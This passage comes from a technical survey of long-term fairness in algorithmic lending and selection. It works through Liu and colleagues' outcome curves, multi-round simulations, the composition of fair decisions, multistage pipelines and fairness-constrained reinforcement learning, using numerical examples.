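Each loan now has two break-even points, one for the borrower's score and one for the lender's profit. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, a loan raises the borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or 67%. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 4 as before, the lender profits on average only above 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even point is the higher one, because a bank loses the amount lent in a default but earns only interest on a repayment.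 Under this assumption, a lender that cares only about profit never lowers a group's mean score, since everyone it approves gains on average. But it refuses people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, whose scores would also have risen on average. A fairness constraint helps the worse-off group if it gets these people approved, and harms the group if it extends approval too far below 67%.

### A worked example and the outcome curve

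In this invented population, everyone belongs to one of two score classes.

| | Repays with probability 0.9 | Repays with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A (80% of applicants) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of group B (20% of applicants) | 30% | 70% |
| Lender's expected profit per loan | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Expected change in the borrower's score | +52.5 | −37.5 |

A lender that maximises profit approves only the reliable class, which is 80% of group A and 30% of group B. Group A's mean rises by 0.8 × 52.5 = 42 points and group B's by 0.3 × 52.5 = 15.75 points.

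Demographic parity forces the lender to choose one approval rate for both groups. Up to 30%, every loan is profitable. Between 30% and 80%, additional loans go to reliable borrowers in A and unreliable ones in B. Weighted by group size, the average profit on these loans is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = +0.1. Above 80%, additional loans lose money in both groups, so the lender sets the rate at 80%. The mean score of group B, which the constraint was meant to protect, now changes by 0.3 × 52.5 − 0.5 × 37.5 = −3 points. The lender's expected profit per applicant also drops, from 0.35 to 0.20.

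Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against its approval rate, assuming the lender approves the highest scores first. They call this the outcome curve. For group B, the curve rises to 15.75 at an approval rate of 30%, falls to zero at 72%, and ends at −10.5 when the lender approves everyone. The curve is always concave because each further loan goes to a less reliable borrower. A policy does active harm if the group's mean falls, and relative harm if the mean rises by less than it would under a lender that only maximised profit. In the example, relative harm begins above 30% and active harm above 72%.

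Demographic parity harms group B here partly because B is small. If B made up more than 25% of applicants, the losses on its unreliable borrowers would outweigh the extra profit from A. The lender would then meet demographic parity by cutting A's approvals to 30%, and B's mean would rise by 15.75 as before. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to B at the rate the lender would choose for A without the constraint lowers B's mean, then demographic parity does active harm whenever B is a small enough share of the population.

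Equal opportunity can be just as sensitive to B's share of applicants. With B at 20%, the most profitable way to satisfy it is to leave B's approvals at 30% and cut A's to about 40%, which gives repayers in both groups a 44% chance of approval. With B at 19%, the lender earns more by keeping A at 80% and approving 85% of B, and B's mean falls by 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse happens, so neither constraint is better in general. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the worse-off group. This happens when a profit-maximising lender already approves a larger share of repayers in that group than in the other, but a smaller share of the group as a whole, which can happen if the group is very unequal internally.

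A small change to the example makes demographic parity beneficial. If the less reliable class repays with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, the lender still loses an average of 0.25 per loan to this class, but each loan now raises the borrower's score by an average of 18.75 points. The best common approval rate is again 80%, and B's mean rises by 25.1 points instead of 15.75.

Because the change in B's mean depends on Δ(x), Liu and colleagues suggest using Δ(x) directly. The lender would maximise the increase in B's mean while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. In the original example it would stop at 30%, and in the altered one it would lend until the budget ran out. The lender would not have to compare B with group A, but it would need a good estimate of how loans affect scores, which is harder to get than approval rates.

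### Credit-score data and measurement error

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the same 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with a population that was 82% white and 18% Black. They counted someone as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. As in the worked example, repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150.

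When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, none of the three rules lowered the mean. At that ratio, the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment before it lends, so it lends much less to begin with, and a fairness constraint can add many borrowers before the group's mean score falls.

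The experiment starts from real scores, but Liu and colleagues chose how much those scores would rise or fall, and nobody followed these borrowers under the different rules. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect of parity can reverse depending on the bank's costs, but weak evidence about what parity would have done to American borrowers. Later work has mostly kept this approach. Valdrighi and colleagues move simulated borrowers up one score class after a repayment and down one after a default, while *Simulating Eutopia* tracks wealth instead.

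Errors in the scores can strengthen the case for a constraint. Suppose the lender ranks group B's members correctly but underestimates some of them, so it lends to only 20% of the group instead of 30%. B's mean then rises by 10.5 points. Any approval rate between 20% and 44% would raise it more, so a constraint that increased lending moderately would help, whereas with accurate scores it could only have hurt. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating a group also lowers its approval rate under demographic parity, which makes overlending less likely, and that the same holds for equal opportunity under a further condition on the errors. Underestimation therefore narrows the range of cases in which fairness constraints do harm. This favours constraints where a lender has reason to think its scores underestimate a group, but not where they overestimate it.

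### A hundred rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of lending, partly because changes in the wider economy may outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) extended the model to 100 steps in the simulator ML-fairness-gym. They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that did so subject to equal opportunity. According to Srinivasan, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the group with worse credit and gave that group significantly more loans. The group also defaulted more, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank.

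Equal opportunity had done no active harm in the one-round experiment. But the simulation used different populations, so repetition alone may not explain the different results. It also isn't obvious that the poorer group was worse off, because it had lower scores but more access to credit.

The simulation also showed that equalising the approval rate of repayers in every round can leave it unequal over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 80% of repayers in both groups in the first year and 40% in the second. If 80 of group A's 100 repayers apply in the first year but only 20 of group B's 100 do, and the rest apply in the second, the bank approves 72 of A's repayers over the two years and 48 of B's. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The paradox is more likely when the population changes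 between rounds.

### How people respond to a decision

People who are refused loans may also change, by saving more or paying off other debts, and a lender's threshold affects how worthwhile that is. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes that refused applicants in each group should have the same chance of qualifying after a limited amount of effort. Suppose a lender approves half of each group using a threshold of 650, and refused applicants score about 640 in group A and 560 in group B. If a year's effort adds 20 points, everyone refused in A can qualify the next year, but nobody refused in B can. The lender satisfies demographic parity, but people in B have little reason to try. In simulations over several rounds, classifiers trained to satisfy equal improvability did well at making the groups' feature distributions more similar. The definition counts only real improvements, such as a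 higher salary, and excludes features that people can manipulate without becoming more creditworthy.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, allow both approved and refused people to change and ask where the population ends up. In their model each person is either qualified or not. The lender can't see this, but it sees a feature such as a credit score, and in each round it picks the thresholds that maximise immediate profit under a fairness constraint. If rₜ is the share of a group that is qualified at time t, then

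rₜ₊₁ = g₀(1 − rₜ) + g₁rₜ

Here g₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified, and g₁ is the share of qualified people who stay so. Both depend on how many people the lender approves and on how people react. Zhang and colleagues describe two opposing effects of approval. It may help people become or stay qualified, because a loan or a job provides resources. It may also reduce their motivation, because they already have what they wanted.

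The share of people who end up qualified depends on how they react to decisions, as a simplified example shows. A lender approves 30% of people at random. In the leg-up case, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.3 after an approval and 0.1 after a refusal, and a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9 after an approval and 0.7 after a refusal. Overall, an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability g₀ = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16, and a qualified person stays qualified with probability g₁ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76. The qualified share settles at g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀) = 40%. The lack-of-motivation case swaps the probabilities for approval and refusal, and the share settles at 60%.

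| Approval rate | Qualified in the long run, leg-up | Qualified in the long run, lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% | 35% |

A constraint that raises a group's approval rate from 30% to 80% increases the group's long-run qualification rate by 25 percentage points in one case and reduces it by 25 in the other.

In the full model, the lender approves qualified people more often and adjusts its thresholds as the groups change. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium still exists if the thresholds vary continuously with the qualification rates and no reaction is certain. They then compare constraints when the equilibrium is unique. If the groups have the same scores for a given level of qualification but react differently to decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the gap in the leg-up case and never narrow it in the lack-of-motivation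 case, and the worse-off group stays behind in both.

The results are more mixed when the groups' scores differ. Suppose unqualified members of B tend to score lower than unqualified members of A, while qualified people score alike and everyone reacts in the same way. In the leg-up case, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates if the lender gains enough from a good decision relative to what it loses from a bad one. Demographic parity may also narrow the gap, or it may overshoot and leave A with the lower rate. Some populations would reach equal qualification rates without any constraint. If the groups' score distributions differ in such a population, imposing either constraint makes the rates unequal.

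Which reaction dominates has to be determined from data, not from the model. Zhang and colleagues point to studies of group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment, which suggests a leg-up. Their own experiments use real credit scores and criminal records but assume how people react. In the credit experiments that assumed a leg-up, demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. In the criminal-record experiments, where the decision was whether to imprison someone, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the 125 settings in which they assumed that imprisonment lowers later reoffending.

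In the model's leg-up case, a lender can raise both groups' long-run qualification rates by lowering its thresholds while still satisfying the constraint. This reduces immediate profit but not necessarily total profit. A lender free to set separate thresholds can sometimes bring the two groups to the same rate. In the simplified leg-up example, a group's long-run rate can be anywhere from 25%, if the lender refuses everyone, to 75%, if it approves everyone. If the other group's range overlaps this one, separate thresholds can equalize the rates. Otherwise, equalizing them requires the lender or the state to change how people fare after a decision, for example by supporting those who were refused.

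### Chance can separate equal groups

These models all start with groups that differ in some way, but Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, start with two identical groups and a selection process that treats them identically. A college with places for fewer than half the population admits "high-type" people first, sharing the places between the groups in proportion to their numbers of high types. It shares any remaining places among low types in the same way. This rule satisfies equalized odds in every round, and Pokharel and colleagues prove that no other deterministic rule fills every place, puts high types first and treats the groups equally.

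Anyone admitted is a high type in the next generation with probability p. A high type who is not admitted stays a high type with a much lower probability, and a low type who is not admitted stays low. On average, the groups converge to the same share of high types, whatever their starting points. That share is p times the fraction of the population the college can admit, so it is 27% when p = 0.9 and the college has places for 30%.

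Actual populations vary around this average. If each group has about 10 people, places for 10% of the population amount to only two, and at some point in 100 generations nearly all the high types tend to come from one group. With groups of about 100, the largest gap between groups still averages roughly half the maximum that the number of places allows. In very large populations the effect almost disappears, so it matters more for promotions within a firm or small fellowship programmes than for university admissions as a whole.

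A gap that has opened by chance closes slowly if college is very effective. In expectation, it shrinks each generation to at most p times its previous size. At p = 0.9 it halves within seven generations, but at p = 0.99 halving can take up to 69. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that parity is not an end point, because disparities keep coming back. Reaching state parity once therefore may not make fairness easy to achieve from then on.

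Gaps become permanent if the leading group gains even a slight further advantage. Pokharel and colleagues let the leading group's rejected members become or remain high types a little more often, for instance because they know more successful people. With p = 0.9 and places for 30%, an extra probability of 0.03 was enough to make the gap last, and at 0.15 or more the trailing group ended up with no high types at all. In a richer simulation with continuous ability, college raised ability by 1 on average. A boost of 0.06 for the rejected members of the leading group, which led only by chance, gave that group about 60% of the places in the long run.

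### When patience makes fairness cheaper

The effects of decisions on later populations can also work in favour of fairness. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), Jabbari and Wang measure what a lender gives up by being fair. Their constraint is the looser form of state parity, which bounds the gap between the groups' mean scores. They define

price of fairness = maximum over all cases of (1 − best fair profit / best profit)

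A price of 0 means fairness costs nothing, and a price of 1 means it takes all the profit in the worst case. For comparison, demographic parity cost the lender 43% of its profit in the worked example, though that figure comes from a single case with a different constraint.

In a single round, the price can be close to 1. Suppose group A is already ahead of group B by the full amount the bound allows. A loan to any member of group A would be profitable and raise the borrower's score, while a loan to any member of group B would lower it. Every loan would widen the gap, so a fair lender can't lend to anyone. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price approaches 1 as the bound approaches zero, even when the two groups have almost identical score distributions and the lender avoids loans that both lose money and lower scores.

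Over many rounds, a lender can lend to people on whom it loses money at first but whose scores tend to rise, like the middle-score applicant in the three-level example. If they keep borrowing, most eventually reach the top score and bring in the maximum profit from then on. As the number of rounds grows, the early losses become a negligible share of the total. The gap between the groups can also close, because people at the top score cannot rise further while others catch up.

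The difficulty is bad luck on the way, since an early default can push a promising borrower down to a score at which no further loan makes sense. Jabbari and Wang's main theorem concerns a lender that keeps lending to people who have succeeded so far. It says that, with probability at least 99%, the gap shrinks and the price falls to about the size of the failure probability, under these conditions:

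- The lender never makes loans that both lose money and lower scores on average.
- Group A's lead comes from people whose scores a loan would raise. Averaged over the whole group, their scores contribute more to A's mean than to B's, by at least an amount β.
- These people fail with a probability of at most β divided by the top score and by a large constant.
- Each success cuts the chance of failing next time to a third or less, and people with the top score never fail.
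- The fairness bound leaves room for β and for the scores of the people the lender never serves.

With a top score of 100, β = 10 and a constant of only 10, the limit on the failure rate is 1%, while the reliable borrowers in the worked example defaulted 10% of the time. Under this limit, every applicant is also either almost certain to repay or so likely to default that a loan would lower the score.

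A second theorem drops the limits on failure and reduces the price to exactly zero, again with probability at least 99%. The lender tries each person many times per round and updates their score by the average result. If a success adds one point and a failure subtracts two, a process of 100 rounds needs about 70 trials per person per round. The theorem also assumes that selection raises the expected score at every level, which rules out people whom a loan would be expected to harm.

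The investment strategy did well in simulations with looser conditions. Jabbari and Wang followed a million simulated applicants for 100 steps. The applicants' chance of success rose linearly with their score, which breaks the one-third condition. The investing lender reduced the gap and earned more in total than a lender that maximised immediate profit. It also earned more than two lenders that limited the gap at every step.

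Investment can't help people to whom the lender never lends. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B start at a score of 20, where a loan would do harm, and everyone else starts at 60 and climbs to 100. The mean rises from 56 to 92 for A and from 48 to 76 for B, so the gap doubles from 8 points to 16. Jabbari and Wang regard a gap that comes from such people as "a very strange situation", and they intend their condition on group A's lead to exclude it. As written, the condition doesn't exclude this case, because A's other members still contribute 12 points more to A's mean than B's other members contribute to B's. The guarantee of a shrinking gap therefore seems to require the two groups to have similar shares of people who never get loans. In the earlier worked example, those shares were 20% and 70%.

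## Why fairness at each step need not add up

A stepwise constraint, which requires fairness in every round, guarantees equal totals if each person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits in each round, the members of each group stay the same, and parity holds over all of those members in every round. With μₜ(g) for group g's average benefit at step t,

J(A) − J(B) = Σₜ γᵗ (μₜ(A) − μₜ(B)) = 0

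The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms influence each other, as when an early loan changes the chances of a later one. Policy P in the three-round example met these conditions, so both groups had the same total number of approvals.

Equal approval rates among applicants do not guarantee equal approval rates among all members of each group. If a lender approves 60% of each group's applicants in every round, but a third of group B stops applying after the first, then in the second round it approves 60% of group A's members and 40% of group B's. Valdrighi and colleagues mention work in which a group's participation depends on how often or how accurately the system approves its members, so a lender's own decisions can cause people to stop applying.

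### When one approval is enough, or every approval is needed

The value of many benefits doesn't simply add up over repeated decisions. A family that needs one mortgage gains little from a second approval, but a small firm that has to renew its credit every year may fail the first time a bank refuses. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in group A has a 75% chance of approval, while half of group B has a 50% chance and the other half is certain of approval. The table shows the results if the lender decides twice, independently and with the same probabilities.

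| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in a single round | 75% | 75% |
| Average number of approvals in two rounds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| At least one approval in two rounds | 93.75% | 87.5% |
| Two approvals in two rounds | 56.25% | 62.5% |

Group B does worse if one approval is enough and better if people need both. Someone with approval probability p gets two approvals with probability p² and at least one with probability 2p − p². The groups have the same average p, but B has the higher average p² because its members' chances are spread out. In both cases, the gap between the groups equals the variance of those chances, 0.0625.

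With more rounds, the gap in "at least one approval" shrinks to under three percentage points by round four, and it keeps closing because almost everyone gets a loan eventually. The gap in "approval every time" keeps growing. After ten rounds, about 6% of A and 50% of B have been approved every time.

Dwork and Ilvento doubt that losing parity in "at least one approval" shows real unfairness. Individuals' chances have become more similar, with the gap between B's two halves shrinking from 50 percentage points after one round to 25 after two. To keep parity, the lender might have to ignore useful information and give everyone in B the same chance. But B's weaker half has a 25% chance of getting nothing in two rounds, against 6% for everyone in A, and an audit of either round alone would not reveal this.

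Equal approval rates also don't determine which members of each group are approved. Suppose a lender approves half of each group in each of two rounds. In group A it approves the same half twice, and in group B it approves one half in the first round and the other half in the second. After two rounds, everyone in B has had a loan, but half of A has had none.

Dwork and Ilvento are mainly concerned with individual fairness, which limits the gap between two people's chances of approval to the distance d between them. They call a set of decisions OR-fair if the chances of at least one approval also differ by no more than d. They prove that individually fair classifiers can fail this test even if everybody faces all of them, as long as some pair of people lies at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses the same classifier twice. If it approves two people with probabilities p and q,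 with p the larger, the gap in their chances of at least one approval is

(p − q)(2 − p − q)

This gap is larger than the original whenever p + q is below 1. For people with chances of 50% and 1%, it grows from 49 percentage points to 73. More tries eventually narrow the gap by bringing both people's chances close to 100%. But if the chances start at 10% and 50%, the gap stays above its original 40 points from the second try through the eighth.

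They also found a condition under which fairness carries over. If an OR-fair set of decisions gives everyone at least a 50% chance of at least one approval, then adding an individually fair classifier that approves everyone with probability at least 50% keeps the set OR-fair. A person's chance of getting nothing is the chance that the old set gives no approval times the chance that the new classifier refuses. Both factors are at most a half, so a gap of at most d between two people in either factor changes the product by at most d/2, and gaps in both change it by at most d. The condition is useful for colleges that admit most applicants, or for groups of lenders that together approve most people. It doesn't cover applicants whom nearly every lender refuses.

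In these results, everyone gets the same number of tries. If two equally qualified students each have a 50% chance of admission at any college, and one can afford one application fee and the other can afford two, their chances of getting in somewhere are 50% and 75%.

Decisions about different tasks can also block each other. Suppose an advertiser bids to show a job advertisement to half of all qualified men and half of all qualified women. A seller of household goods outbids it for 20% of the men and 60% of the women, regardless of their qualifications. The job advertisement then reaches 40% of the qualified men and 20% of the qualified women. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such conflicts can arise between any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, whatever rule settles the competing bids. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser by lottery before looking at the person, and let only that advertiser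 decide. This preserves fairness for both, but people see fewer advertisements.

### Stages that people drop out of

Employers often interview some applicants and then hire some of the interviewees. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues prove in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) that the final selection does satisfy parity in this setting if each stage satisfies it among the people who reached that stage. If an employer interviews half of each group and hires a fifth of each group's interviewees, it hires 10% of each group. The same argument works for equal opportunity if the comparison covers only qualified people.

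This doesn't contradict the example of the borrowers who need two approvals, because parity there held over everyone in the second round, including people refused in the first. Among those with a first approval, 75% of group A and 83% of group B got a second one. Whether the result applies therefore depends on the population over which the lender measures parity.

Equal opportunity at each stage also may not produce equal opportunity overall if the stages disagree on who is qualified. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fair Pipelines* that someone can be good at a job but have a poor résumé because nobody advised them on how to write one. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job, and 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B have a good résumé. The employer interviews 80% of the people with good résumés and nobody else, then hires half of the capable people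 it interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, yet the employer hires 36 of the capable people in A and 24 in B.

A fair final stage can't always repair an unfair early one. If an employer interviews only one or two members of a minority group, it can't hire more than that from the group, even if it chooses fairly among the interviewees.

The people a candidate is compared with may also change from stage to stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Two equally good candidates may have the same chance of being hired, but if one always joins a team with a star and the other always joins a weaker team, only the second gets promoted. The company has compared each of them fairly with their teammates. Repeating the same kind of decision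 about the same people increases unfairness only gradually, but a process that changes the comparison group can be arbitrarily unfair after two stages. This can happen without malice, since a company might pair every minority recruit with a more experienced colleague as a mentor, who is then more likely to be promoted.

### Rates with changing denominators

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay, and their number can change from round to round. In this example, the lender approves 50% of qualified applicants in both groups in the first round and all of them in the second.

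| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified applicants | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Group A, approved | 50 | 300 | 350 (87.5%) |
| Group B, qualified applicants | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B, approved | 150 | 100 | 250 (62.5%) |

This is Simpson's paradox, which also appeared in the simulated lending described earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) write a group's overall rate as a weighted average of its rates in each round. Each round's weight is the share of the group's qualified applicants who apply in that round. Group A's weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and group B's are 3/4 and 1/4, so most of group B's qualified applicants apply when the lender is strict. Weighting the two rounds equally would give 75% for both groups and hide the difference.

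*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case. In the first round, one member of the blue group and 100 members of the red group apply to a bank, which refuses them all. In the second, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant apply, and the bank approves them all. The two groups have the same approval rate in each round, but overall the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

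They add that summing each round's gap to measure fairness gives the bank a reason to treat members of the same group differently. Suppose the bank had made its one loan to a red applicant in the first round instead of the second. It would have lent to the same number of red applicants, but the gaps would have been 1 point and 100 points instead of zero. A bank that minimises the sum of the gaps would therefore prefer to lend to someone who applies when few others do. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination.

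Their alternative, Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT), sums over time before dividing. At each step a group has a supply, such as the number of its qualified applicants approved, and a demand, such as the number who applied. If S and D are the group's expected discounted totals of supply and demand, its long-term benefit rate is S/D. A policy's bias is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Counting all applicants as demand gives a long-term version of demographic parity, and counting only qualified ones gives a version of equal opportunity. With only one step, the definition is the same as the static one. Without discounting, the bias in the table above is 25 points.

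This ratio is awkward for reinforcement learning. Most algorithms rely on the fact that a return equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state, and a ratio of two returns can't be split up that way. Xu and colleagues get around this with the quotient rule. An algorithm that improves a policy by small changes needs the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the policy's parameters. The gradient of the ratio is

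∇(S/D) = ∇S/D − S∇D/D²

S and D are ordinary returns, so existing methods can estimate everything on the right-hand side. The algorithm maximises the lender's return minus a constant α times the squared bias. It does this by adjusting each action's "advantage" (how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state) to reflect the action's effect on the groups' rates. With more than two groups, the exact bias depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so the algorithm replaces it with a smooth approximation that takes all the groups into account.

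Xu and colleagues tested this in three simulations against a standard algorithm that ignores fairness and two earlier methods of reducing bias. In lending, ELBERT reduced the gap in the approval rates of repayers to 0.02, 87.5% lower than with the standard algorithm and more than 75% lower than with the other two. In a simulated epidemic, where the program chose whom to vaccinate, ELBERT's bias was 0.01 and its reward matched the standard algorithm's. One of the earlier methods reached the same bias but earned much less reward. In the third simulation, where the program divided 30 units of attention among five sites to discover incidents, ELBERT had the lowest bias and the highest reward.

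The ratio's weakness is that a group's rate can rise because its demand falls. In the table, if 50 of the qualified members of B whom the lender refused had lost their jobs and become unqualified, B's rate would have risen from 62.5% to 71.4% with no extra loans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the level of demand and show that the algorithm also works with extra terms that keep demand from becoming too high or too low. To use these terms, the designer has to decide how many qualified applicants or infected people there should be, which is a judgment about the groups' condition rather than their rates.

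### Small gaps that accumulate

Lenders rarely achieve exact parity, so stepwise constraints usually allow a small gap ω. If the gap always favours the same group, the discounted total can reach

ω + γω + γ²ω + … = ω/(1 − γ)

With ω = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 2. A gap of that size matters more when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 50% of group A and 48% of group B at each step, their totals are 50 and 48, a difference of 4%. If it approves 4% of A and 2% of B, it stays within the same tolerance, but the totals are 4 and 2, so B gets half as much as A.

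Keeping the total gap below 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would require a tolerance of 0.001 at each step, which an auditor would struggle to verify. With approval rates near 50%, each group would need about 500,000 applicants in a round for the standard error of that round's measured gap to be as low as 0.001.

Accidental gaps partly cancel out. If each of 100 rounds has a gap of 0.02 in a random direction, the undiscounted total is typically around 0.2, compared with 2 when all the gaps are in the same direction. But if loans to group A are more profitable at the margin, a lender that maximises profit will use the whole tolerance in A's favour every time.

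Du, Muthirayan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making*, make the same objection to stepwise tolerances, noting that the accumulated gap can grow in proportion to time. They propose constraining the signed gaps to sum to zero. Their algorithm, LoTFair, keeps a running penalty for each direction. After a round that favours A, it raises the penalty for favouring A again and lowers the penalty for favouring B. It needs only information from the previous round. Under assumptions that include convexity, they prove that the accumulated gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap tends to zero. The total may still become large. A total that grows like the square root of the number of rounds would satisfy the theorem, but it could reach 100 after 10,000 rounds, when the average would be 0.01.

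When people must pass several stages, the gaps allowed at each stage multiply. Bower and colleagues show that if a minority's qualified members pass one stage at 1 + ε times the majority's rate and the next at 1 + δ times the majority's rate, they pass both at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate. In their example, an employer has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, all equally likely to be qualified, and hires two people. Tripling the minority's relative chances raises its expected number of hires from 0.2 to 0.5, whether this happens at the interview or the hiring stage. Disadvantages multiply too. If a group's members pass each of five stages at 90% of the other group's rate, they pass all five at only 59% of it.

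### Equal decisions and unequal conditions

Policy P approved loans equally for both groups but left them in different conditions, because loans lowered group B's scores on average. Even if a loan helps everyone equally, parity in approvals can preserve an existing gap between the groups.

Suppose each approval raises the borrower's score by 5 points on average in both groups, and group A starts at a mean of 59 and group B at 50. If the lender approves 60% of each group in every round, both means rise by 3 points a round and the gap stays at 9 points. Any other approval rate shared by both groups also leaves the gap unchanged. The lender can close the gap in three rounds by approving everyone in B and 40% of A in each round, which brings both means to 65. This violates demographic parity by 60 percentage points in every round. As long as loans affect both groups equally, any policy that closes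 the gap must violate demographic parity in at least one round.

Applying the stepwise constraint to scores instead of approvals can reduce a lender's earnings. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, the investing lender earned more than a lender under that constraint.

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, recommend constraining both short-term and long-term unfairness. They argue that fairness at each step does not correct past discrimination, while long-term fairness alone does not limit the bias of any single decision. They measure both with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Short-term unfairness is the effect of group membership on the current decision, either directly or through features that the lender has no good reason to use. Long-term unfairness is its effect on a later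 decision through features that earlier decisions have changed. The system minimises its errors subject to a separate limit on each. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, fairness got worse over time without a constraint or with only a static one, while their method achieved long-term fairness over several steps.

Their short-term condition is easier than demographic parity to combine with long-term goals, because it allows approval rates to differ between groups for reasons considered legitimate. The condition depends on a correct causal graph and on agreement about which reasons are legitimate.

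### What stepwise constraints rule out

Unequal steps can add up to equal totals, as they did under policy Q, so requiring fairness at every step may rule out policies that are good for both the lender and the applicants. Du and colleagues describe a round in which all the applicants from one group are qualified and none from the other are. A lender that must equalise approval rates in that round has to approve unqualified applicants or reject qualified ones.

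Suppose this happens twice, with ten applicants from each group in both rounds. In the first round only group A's applicants would repay, and in the second only group B's would. As before, the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If it approves everyone who would repay, it makes 10 loans to each group and earns 20. If it has to approve equal shares in each round, each pair of loans, one to each group, brings one repayment and one default, for a loss of 3. Its most profitable option is then to refuse everyone, so it earns nothing and nobody gets a loan, although the two groups would have received the same number of loans overall without the constraint.

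Emelianov and colleagues measured how much precision a multistage selection process loses when it must be fair at every stage rather than only in its final selection. Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. In two-stage simulations built from data on income, reoffending and credit, the best rule that was fair only at the end had up to 1.6 times the precision of the best rule that was fair at every stage. They also proved that this ratio can't exceed one divided by the share of candidates selected, so it is at most about 3.3 for an employer who selects 30%.

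The same simulations give a reason to require fairness at each step. When Emelianov and colleagues required fairness only at the end, the groups' pass rates at the first stage sometimes differed by as much as 60 percentage points. When the selector knew each person's group from the start, requiring fairness at every stage reduced precision only slightly, but requiring it only at the end tended to produce larger first-stage gaps. When the selector learned the group only at the second stage, those gaps were smaller and requiring fairness at every stage reduced precision more. In most cases either the loss of precision or the gap was small, but in some both were large.

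### Making each step fair while learning

Under a stepwise constraint, no one has to wait for fairness, and the constraint doesn't depend on a forecast like the one behind policy Q. An auditor can check approval rates after every round, but can check whether totals are equal only when the process is over.

Deng and colleagues developed a learning algorithm for lenders that want to maximise long-run reward under such a constraint. Their process consists of repeated episodes, such as one season of mortgage applications after another, each with a fixed number of steps. The constraint is demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. The lender knows an applicant's score but not whether the applicant would repay, and it doesn't know in advance how its decisions change people's scores. In each episode the algorithm does the following:

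- It estimates rewards and transition probabilities for each group by counting what happened in earlier episodes.
- It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried in a given state, so that it keeps exploring.
- It looks for the policy with the highest estimated total reward that satisfies the fairness constraint at every step, within a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate.
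- It approves applicants at every score with at least a small probability, which also shrinks over time.

Finding the best policy is an optimisation problem with quadratic constraints when written in terms of occupancy measures. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so Deng and colleagues use a commercial solver.

They prove that, with high probability and after enough episodes, both the average violation and the loss of reward compared with the best fair policy shrink roughly like k^(−1/3), where k is the number of episodes. Halving the violation therefore takes about eight times as many episodes. So although the constraint is meant to protect people at every step, people in early episodes get less protection than those in later ones.

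The proof also needs strong assumptions. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step with some minimum probability, which rules out the three-level lending example, where nobody moves directly from a low score to a high one. The best fair policy must approve and refuse people at every score with some minimum probability, which rules out a simple threshold. The algorithm also needs to know whether each applicant would have repaid, even if the lender refused the loan.

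Deng and colleagues tested the method on a simulation with five score levels and eight steps per episode. The scores and repayment rates came from American credit data, but they chose how decisions would change the scores. They also made the lender's interests conflict sharply with parity. A repayment from one group earned nine times as much as one from the other at the same score, and a default in the less profitable group cost nine times as much. At a given level of reward, their method had smaller violations than a lender that only subtracted a penalty for squared gaps, and its results varied less between runs. They don't claim to solve the problem of groups' long-term well-being, which they attribute to the difference between what the lender is rewarded for and what is good for borrowers.

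## Planning under a fairness constraint

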